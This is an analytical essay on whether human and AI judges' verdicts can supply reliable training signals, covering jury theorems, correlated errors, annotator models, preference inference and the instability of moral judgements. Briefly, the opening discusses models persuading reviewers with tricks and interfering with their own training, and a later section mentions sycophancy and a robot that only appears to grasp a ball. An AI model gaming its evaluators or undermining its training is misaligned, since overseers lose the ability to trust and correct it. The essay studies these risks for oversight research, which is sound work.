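Reviewers' approval would also be hard for a model to exploit if it were as inconsistent as the researchers' verdicts in *TASTE*. If two reviewers agree about as often as two coin flips match, a model can learn little from one reviewer's approval, either about doing good research or about persuading reviewers with tricks. More verdicts per proposal would give the model a clearer signal, but that signal would include any biases the reviewers share. Human researchers also want approval, so their work goes through a similar selection. Bowkis and colleagues expect the selection pressure to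 be stronger for AI and its mistakes to look less familiar to reviewers. Both expectations are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that AI-written research will certainly contain more errors.

One objection to the claim about safe trials is that science has made enormous progress despite poor individual judgement, because later experiments expose mistakes. Machine learning advanced rapidly even though its review committees disagreed on half of the accepted papers, because other researchers could try the published methods and keep those that worked.

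Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way. But they argue that correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and that it might come too late in AI safety. An overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

This answer is strong for some errors but not all. Companies release flawed models, notice the problem and fix it, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became sycophantic. The premise applies to faults that stay hidden until a system is capable enough to cause irreversible harm. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, many faults may appear while they are still minor. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about sudden changes. For example, a model that learned to interfere with its own training could undermine many earlier findings at once.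 The argument therefore depends heavily on how closely the failures of future systems resemble those of current ones, and no experiment on current systems can settle that.

Researchers can still test whether AI models make sound research judgements where the answer is now known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking projects that finished after a model's training data ends, giving the model the notes from partway through, and comparing its decisions with what later happened. This creates an answer key, but only for questions that somebody managed to answer, which are probably easier to judge than those that remain open.

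## Can truth be recovered from agreement among judges?

Without an answer key, the judges' verdicts may be the only evidence about a difficult answer. Statisticians have several methods for inferring the truth from them. Each method assumes something about how judges make mistakes, and the verdicts alone cannot confirm that assumption.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It applies to a group voting between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is greater than one half, and their errors are independent, so one member's error makes the others' errors neither more nor less likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right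 approaches 100%.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large group magnifies whatever tendency its members have, including a weakness for confident wrong answers.

The theorem also requires a correct option. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds that what makes an option correct must not depend on the vote. A question about the crash rate for drivers with mild dementia meets this condition, but the question of whether the safety of strangers outweighs an old man's say over his own life may not. If it doesn't, even a huge majority shows only what most judges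 favour.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Judges can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. Two crowdworkers in different countries may read the same misleading evidence, follow the same vague instructions and trust the same confident tone. These shared causes make their errors correlated, so if one judge is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then n judges carry about as much information as

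n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, 101 judges are worth 101 / 21, or about five. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 of them. Hiring more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that this also depends on whether the common causes ever push judges' accuracy below 50%. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. Average accuracy is 60%, but the majority of a very large panel will be right on only about 75% of the questions, and adding more judges won't help. If accuracy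 instead varied between 55% and 65%, the errors would still be correlated, but the majority of a large enough panel would nearly always be right.

Dietrich (2008) argued that Condorcet's two premises, that judges are right more often than not and that their errors are independent, are never justified together. Judges are plausibly right more often than not across all questions, but then their errors are not independent. Making the errors independent requires holding their common causes fixed, for instance by considering only false claims in a confident tone, and judges may well be wrong about most of those. A later version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for questions that mislead everyone. Under its assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

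Combining human annotators' judgments can reduce errors or increase them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examines how people's errors vary with the frequency of what they are looking for. Crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals, even though their members shared a bias. But at the two most extreme frequencies, error rates rose as the crowd grew, which happens when the average individual is usually wrong.

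AI judges seem to share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A simulation predicted that the majority would be right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items. In a test on preference comparisons, the effective number of independent judges was 2.0.

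In the sentence task, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. The models could all have given the same defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence and been marked wrong. The true number of independent votes may therefore be somewhat higher than two, but it is probably well below nine.

Agreement is better evidence of correctness when there are many ways to be wrong. If ten people independently calculate the same seven-digit number, they are probably right, because mistakes would have led them to different answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if no single wrong answer attracts more than a third of the errors, any answer with over a third of the votes must be correct. If all errors fall on one wrong answer, no level of agreement guarantees correctness. A preference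 comparison has only one wrong answer, so even a unanimous verdict could be a shared mistake.

### Estimating each judge's accuracy

A simple majority gives the best and worst judges equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each judge's accuracy from the judges' answers alone. A program starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct and calculates how often each judge matches them, separately for each possible true answer. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the judges who appear accurate, and uses the new answers to update its estimates of the judges. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

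The weights can overturn a majority. If a judge who is right 90% of the time chooses B and two who are right 60% of the time choose A, the odds in favour of B are

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 / 2.25 = 4

so B is correct with a probability of 80%, assuming that A and B were equally likely beforehand.

It may seem strange that answers alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose the true answers are evenly split between A and B, and the judges' errors are independent. For two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement rate then satisfies

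2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Say the first judge agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is 0.16 for each pair that includes the first judge and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Combining the three equations gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

Therefore, either the first judge is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, or the first is right 10% of the time and the others 40%.

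The method cannot distinguish judges who are mostly right from judges who are mostly wrong, and neither can an agreement rate alone. Two independent judges agree on 58% of the questions whether each is right 70% of the time or only 30%. More data would not help, because the recorded verdicts would be equally probable if every true answer were reversed and each judge's accuracy were replaced by their error rate. Anyone using the method has to assume that the judges generally do better than chance, and starting from the majority verdict builds in that assumption.

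Dawid-Skene works well when judges beat chance and differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three labels per item. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, majority vote was right 85.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. In another simulation, where annotators' error rates depended on the true category, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%.

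Shared mistakes are much harder to correct. Imagine ten judges comparing 1,000 pairs of answers, 200 of which contain a confident wrong answer. Nine judges always choose that answer and are right on the other 800 pairs, while the tenth, a specialist, is always right. Dawid-Skene would estimate that the nine are 100% accurate and the specialist 80%, the reverse of the truth. On Kohli's panel, Dawid-Skene and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

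Some newer methods allow for shared bias among judges. *JABER* (2026) describes one that treats correctness and shared bias as possible explanations of an agreement and reassesses both as more verdicts come in. Such a method needs information beyond the agreement itself to distinguish them, such as a judge known not to share the bias. The rise in agreement among the most confident *TASTE* researchers could also reflect either correctness or shared bias.

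Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene approach to preference data and give less weight to comparisons on which reliable judges disagree. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. The calculation is the same under either description, and a judge who consistently holds minority values gets a low reliability score, just as a careless one does.

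Another option is to check whether each judge agrees with herself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking annotators against experts works poorly when the task is to state a preference, because two careful people may legitimately choose differently. They propose monitoring self-consistency instead, which can expose someone who picks at random to save effort. But a judge who is fooled by the same trick every time would pass this check, because her answers are consistent.

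### Asking judges what others will say

A specialist who sees through a common mistake often knows that most people make it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this in a method they published in *Nature* in 2017. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it, then selected the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that was more common than people had predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what percentage of others will say yes. Many say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to get it wrong. If 65% say yes and the average prediction was 75%, the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular, because 35% chose it when only 25% were expected to.

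The method can work even when most people are wrong, because their predictions reflect both possibilities. Suppose everyone understands that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it were not. Nobody is completely certain which is true, so the average prediction falls between 65% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 65%, and "yes" is less popular than predicted. The method requires people to have a fairly good idea of how others would vote in each case, and "yes" votes to be more common when "yes" is true.

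Those conditions can fail when specialists overestimate what other judges know. Suppose 90% of judges accept a false claim and expect 95% of people to accept it, while the other 10% are specialists who reject it. If the specialists expect 85% to accept it, the average prediction is 94%. Actual acceptance is only 90%, so the method correctly labels the claim false. If the specialists think the mistake is obvious and expect only 30% to accept the claim, the average prediction falls to 88.5%, which is below actual acceptance, so the method labels the claim true.

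Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and estimates of the price of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. The errors could be counted because every question had an answer key, so the results are little evidence of how the method performs on questions that no judge can answer. On a question of values, the method selects whichever view is more common than people expected. People misjudged how common the view was, but that is no reason to think the view is right.

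An earlier method, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004, uses the same two questions to reward honesty. Respondents earn more if their own answer is more common than people predicted, and if their predictions are accurate. Prelec reasoned that people treat their own opinion as evidence about how common it is, so they tend to expect it to be more common than others predict. If everyone reasons this way from the same starting beliefs, and others answer honestly, a respondent can expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

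John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Of the psychologists given its incentive for honesty, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because few people would falsely confess to fraud. But the truth serum also rewards honest answers that are wrong.

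### Separating what people want from how they err

All these methods estimate which answer is correct. Preference-based training also tries to infer what people want, and here the ambiguity goes deeper. Consider a judge who always picks the more confident of two answers. At least three accounts predict every choice she makes:

- She wants accurate answers and mistakes confidence for accuracy.
- She wants confident answers and picks them without error.
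- She wants hesitant answers and always picks the one she likes less.

The third account is absurd, but her choices don't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

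Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account of what a person wants and how she pursues it doesn't work either. Reversing both parts takes only a few extra words, so the account in which she wants the opposite is about as simple as the sensible one. The account in which she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly, is among the simplest. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer, because it must specify when people err and by how much.

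One could also watch the judge in other situations. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in poker against Bob. She may want his money and think her hand is stronger, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is stronger. In practice, seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would show which is true. But this assumes that people pursue their goals better when they know more, which behaviour alone cannot establish.

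That assumption is hard to doubt, and people infer one another's wants every day. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants and mistakes are plausible. Their result therefore leaves the inference possible, but requires developers to choose such assumptions and defend them. This is easy in the case of the judge who supposedly wants hesitant answers. It is harder for a user who prefers flattery, because he may be mistaking praise for an honest assessment, or he may want to feel better.

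### Learning a person's biases from known goals

One way to add assumptions is to observe people on tasks where their goals are known, learn how they err, and use that to infer their goals on other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards on some squares. Some agents were short-sighted or overconfident, and others gave in to small rewards nearby. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then had it infer the rewards in 1,000 more.

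Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the maximum, compared with 79.7% when the agents were assumed to be rational apart from random errors and 67.0% when they were assumed to be perfectly rational. In a version with no known rewards, the method earned 86.4% when the team started the network from the assumption that the agents were close to rational, and 2.6% when they did not. The agents' behaviour was equally informative in both cases, but without the assumption the network could not distinguish what they were pursuing from what they were avoiding.

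The method has drawbacks even in this simple setting. For perfectly rational agents, an exact model of their reasoning earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They did not test real people, whose errors are far more varied.

### Modelling what the judge believed

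Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a narrower assumption, that the developer knows what the judge believed had happened. The developer can then treat the feedback as a rating of what the judge believed had happened instead of what actually happened. If a judge praises a robot hand that only appears to be holding a ball, the developer can infer that she wants the robot to grasp the ball.

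Suppose a judge scores three programs that all work. She gives 1 to the first, which is safe, and 1 to the second, which has a security flaw she misses. She gives −4 to the third, which has a flaw she notices. A reward model given information about both flaws but not about her mistake would average the flawed programs' scores to −1.5 and estimate that a flaw lowers the score by 2.5 points. A developer who knows she missed one flaw can tell that she takes off 5 points when she notices one, so she would have given the second program −4 if she had noticed its flaw.

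A judge's values can be recovered from her scores only if she sometimes notices flaws. If she never does, a reward function that rewards flaws fits her scores as well as one that penalises them. Lang and Forré prove that her values are recoverable if every possible combination of relevant features is a weighted sum of combinations she sometimes believes she sees. She can therefore misjudge many programs, as long as her beliefs about other programs provide the combinations needed.

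The proof assumes that the developer knows the judge's beliefs, that the judge's values add up feature by feature, and that the judge can give an exact score. Comparisons provide less information than scores, so the guarantee may not hold for them. Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's internal features to represent what is in an answer. To represent what a judge would believe, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator. An earlier, less capable version of the model might also work, since it could miss the same things people miss. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. The proposal also assumes that the judge has fixed values, so it would treat a non-attitude as a real preference.

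### Carrying assumptions over from checkable tasks

Developers can test several of these assumptions where an answer key exists. They can measure how often judges beat chance, how strongly their errors correlate, and whether the specialists know they are outnumbered. They can also plant security flaws to learn which ones a judge overlooks. They can then use these measurements to interpret the same judges' verdicts on tasks that nobody can check.

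This assumes that people err in the same way on questions with an answer key and questions without one. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of the same bias across many tasks "very strong", because people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. Questions with an answer key may also be easier than the rest. The debate proposal that tolerates a fraction ε of human errors makes a similar assumption. Measurements of accuracy also carry over only to questions that have a correct answer, so a judge's record on chemistry cannot show that her values are right.

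If judges' error rates changed, developers might notice a change in agreement but couldn't tell from it whether the judges were now mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose independent judges are each right 70% of the time on checkable tasks, so any two agree 58% of the time. On a new task without an answer key, they agree 52% of the time. A developer can tell that something has changed, but would expect 52% agreement whether each judge was now right 60% of the time or 40% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority would be right 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

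## Do people have stable answers to moral questions?

Researchers can't test moral judgement by planting errors, because people disagree about which answers are right, and some philosophers doubt that any are. They can still measure whether a person gives the same answer twice, whether irrelevant changes in wording or order alter it, and whether the person notices when someone else has changed it. Most moral answers stay the same when the question is repeated. Changes in wording or order make more difference, and people often defend an answer they never gave.

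### Asking the same question twice

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. About a week later, they judged the same cases again, with new names for the characters.

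On average, 14% of the answers had crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across cases. The typical reversal covered more than half the scale. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six answers, usually one or two, so a few careless people can't explain the result.

Most of the reversals do not seem to have come from people thinking the case over, which gives philosophers more reason to worry about them. To test whether reflection explained the reversals, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about the case. Answers that had reversed once were also much more likely to reverse again. The researchers take this as further evidence against reasoned change, because a reasoned change should last.

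This second argument is weaker than it looks. Judging by the published figures, very roughly a third of the reversed answers flipped back. If answers fluctuated purely at random, half would have flipped back, because someone who has said yes once and no once is equally likely to say either the third time. So some of the changes probably lasted, at least for a week.

Studies of kidney allocation are closer to preference-based training, because participants choose between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) showed people 60 pairs of imaginary patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeatedly showed six pairs, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their details.

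In the second of two experiments, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice. On three controversial pairs of patients, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Answers to one of these pairs split 53% to 47%. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. Mistaken clicks don't explain the changes, because people had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

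*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Those who weighed more factors or took longer to answer were less stable, though the link with time was modest. Instability therefore seems to come largely from difficult choices and not just from inattention.

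### Changing the order or the wording

When someone answers the same question differently a week later, it is seldom clear why, because many things can change in a week. In experiments on order and wording, researchers change one thing that should not matter and compare randomly assigned groups. Early studies of this kind tested ordinary people, and some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better. The philosophy news site Daily Nous calls this reply the expertise defence in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

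Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* with several kinds of moral scenario, including two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a bystander saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one. In the push version, he saves the five by pushing a heavy person into the trolley's path. The table shows the share of each group that rated the two actions as equally good or bad. The figures come from Schwitzgebel's 2011 summary, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*.

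| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

In the trolley problem, people who see the push case first tend to condemn pushing and then judge flipping the switch more harshly to match. Those who see the switch case first are less likely to carry their approval of it over to the push. The order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's.

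A larger 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people took on the trolley cases but did not reduce the order effect. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the paired actions equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. This group had only 99 members, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

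The order effect could appear even if people reached the same conclusions whichever case they saw first, because participants rated the first case before seeing the second. A philosopher who approved of the switch and then changed her mind after reading about the push would still have an approving rating on record unless she went back and revised it.

Philosophers' views on general principles are a better test, because participants gave them after seeing both cases. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first, compared with 46% after seeing the push case first. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the order effect on principles did not replicate.

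The evidence on wording is stronger. Participants in the 2015 study read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two responses. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die.

When philosophers first saw such a case, 79% chose the gamble if the options mentioned deaths, but only 32% chose it if the options mentioned people saved. At least 47% of philosophers would therefore have answered differently under the other wording. The gap among other academics was 40 points. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were influenced by the wording just as much.

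The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be sensible. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. If so, the wording should have had the same influence on the second case people saw, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that choices there moved closer to an even split.

### Non-attitudes in training data

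Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in ratings collected for AI research. They place answers on a scale by how much each reveals about a person's values. Non-attitudes, at the bottom, reveal nothing. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are answers people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so they carry some information but may not hold in another context. Genuine preferences, at the top, stay much the same across time and wording. A separate category covers measurement failures, such as a judge misreading the reply.

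A developer can place an answer on this scale by repeating the question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing the answer with the same person's answers to related questions. None of these checks can detect when two judges consistently understand "helpful" differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues first examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases where someone had scored identical replies at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

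The 25 non-attitudes are poor evidence that people lack moral views, because all of them involved either generic exchanges such as greetings or requests for facts. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They classed cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so greetings were always more likely than political statements to count as non-attitudes.

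In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, again out of 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Some participants may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests. Only the first mentioned ignoring alarms, and its average rating was 15 points higher. A single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent.

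In the paper's simulation, removing the less consistent judges reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The simulation drew panels of five judges and counted a rating above 50 as "harmful". Verdicts changed on 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the judges, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

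Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much each judge's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that judge's ratings. This differs from the usual meaning of inconsistency, since the judges did not rate the same request twice. A judge with no view on privacy would score as inconsistent, but so could one who carefully separates trivial privacy requests from serious ones.

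The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, though the paper describes the full 13.2 points as the shift from filtering.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the gap that inconsistency is biased towards permissive verdicts. But the more permissive judges may hold different values. If so, filtering for consistency would exclude one side of a disagreement about values while appearing to remove noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, but their result shows that the choice of judges matters a great deal when panels are small.

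### When someone else changes the answer

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, demonstrated it for moral opinions with a trick clipboard. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements, for example that large-scale government monitoring of internet traffic to fight crime should be forbidden. When participants turned back to explain their answers, a hidden paper slip had reversed two of the statements, for instance by changing "forbidden" to "permitted".

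People noticed 47% of the reversals, including those they only mentioned suspecting afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued fluently for it. People were less likely to miss a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where they had chosen the very end of the scale.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to preference-based training. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu immediately showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. In 91% of these 200 swaps, they did not object.

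The texts came from a general set of chatbot conversations, not specifically moral ones. One was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. People probably care less about choosing between such texts than about their moral opinions, which may be why these participants noticed fewer swaps than Hall's did.

Failing to notice a swap doesn't mean that a person had no preference. In 34.5% of all swaps, people raised no objection but gave an explanation that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In another 21%, the explanation fitted the substituted answer. The rest of the unnoticed swaps drew vague comments such as "Good response. I like it". The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is also not an error rate for training data, because real training does not secretly swap answers. In practice, a judge's written explanation is weak evidence that she had a settled reason for her choice.

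In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly reversing some labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved for a small model when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger model at about 33%. Yet with 30% of the labels reversed, the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer in new comparisons fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

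Wu presents this as damage that standard checks miss. Much of it is the usual effect of random errors, which shrink the gap between two answers but don't change which one is ahead. The weaker signal still matters because the model learns a weaker preference for good answers over bad ones.

Which labels were wrong mattered more. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers had the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. The kidney studies found that people's answers are least stable on close choices, so real instability may do more harm than the same number of errors spread at random.

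### What instability proves

If someone says one week that a surgeon should sacrifice a patient to save five others, and the next week that the surgeon should not, at least one of those answers is wrong. This holds even if the right answer is whatever follows from their own values, because the same values cannot support both answers. Someone who gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time is therefore right at most 86% of the time on that question, and only 14% of the time if their usual answer is wrong.

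The wording experiment allows a similar calculation for a group. If the gamble was the right choice, philosophers were right 79% of the time under one wording and 32% under the other, or about 56% on average. If the certain option was right, the average was about 44%, so they did about as well as chance whichever ethical theory is correct.

Both calculations assume that one option is better. The two disaster responses save the same number of people on average, so a philosopher could reasonably regard them as equally good and pick either. Two kidney patients may also have equally strong claims. Someone forced to choose between equally good options can choose differently the second time without contradicting themselves. But ties are a poor explanation for the reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, because their participants could answer "neither" and instead moved from one side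 of the scale to the other.

Even if the two options were tied, the question writer's choice of words would teach a reward model to prefer one of them. If the options mentioned deaths, the philosophers' choices would put the gamble ahead by ln(0.79 / 0.21), or about 1.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If they mentioned people saved, the certain option would lead by about 0.75.

A different objection is that people may change their answers because they are learning what they think. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them. If these participants were working out their priorities, a developer should give their later answers more weight. But if they were getting tired and ignoring details, their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell which happened from choices alone, and recommend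 asking people for their reasons.

Learning probably explains some of the reversals but not most of them, because few people reported changing their minds after thought or discussion. But these studies lasted only a few weeks. Over years, people revise their moral views in response to arguments and experience, so a model trained on their old answers would reflect views they no longer hold.

Some answers should also depend on context. A judge may want a chatbot to be blunt with a student and gentle with someone grieving, and these preferences do not conflict. But context justifies different answers only when the situations differ in a relevant way. In the repeated kidney choices, the patients were identical, and only the date and the screen layout had changed.

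A stable answer can still be wrong. Someone who always gives the kidney to whichever patient drank less alcohol will be consistent even if he ignores everything else that matters. The most stable participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues tended to use simpler rules, so selecting judges for consistency could favour people who consider less. On the uncontroversial kidney pairs, nearly everyone agreed and hardly anyone changed their answer. They may well have been right, but a shared prejudice would have produced the same agreement and stability.

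## How reliable are judgements on politically contested questions?

Some political arguments are about factual questions with known answers that people resist for political reasons, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Others are about values, such as whether a woman's right to decide outweighs any claim of the fetus. Most policy questions mix the two. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs a rise would eliminate, and on how to weigh higher pay for some workers against lost work for others.

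Suppose a developer tells judges to "prefer the less biased answer". On the cause of global warming, the less biased answer reports the evidence correctly, even if one party likes it better. On abortion, most judges would probably look for an answer that presents both positions fairly. On the minimum wage, a judge has to check both the estimates of job losses and whether the answer avoids taking a side on the trade-off. Her choice could reflect a wrong estimate, a guess about something she has never considered, or a settled view of what matters more. Two judges can follow the instruction honestly and still pick opposite answers because they disagree about which parts of a question are factual.

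### Judging claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested how well people judge 121 factual claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The claims came from the CheckCOVID dataset, whose expert annotators had checked each claim against scientific journal articles and labelled it true or false.

Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of discussion with AI. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, or a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

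| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper reports that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges mainly because the single adviser made them less accurate. When the adviser attacked a correct answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

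The researchers also picked the 51 debate judges from those who had already worked with the single adviser, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully. These judges were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before hearing the adviser, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

The study is weaker evidence about political resistance to facts than its subject suggests. Sceptics and mainstream judges started with similar accuracy, and many of the claims, such as one about whether men or women have more antibodies after exposure, have no obvious political side. Someone who strongly supports masks might even want to reject the claim about cloth masks. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) similarly found no clear effect of crowdworkers' politics on how they rated the truth of political statements. But the workers overrated the truth of statements from the Australian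 Labor Party, so recruiting equal numbers from each side would not necessarily remove a systematic error.

The answer key relied on scientific institutions that some judges probably distrust. Their distrust is not evidence that a label is wrong. A developer can reasonably use the key, but some judges will probably see the result as partisan.

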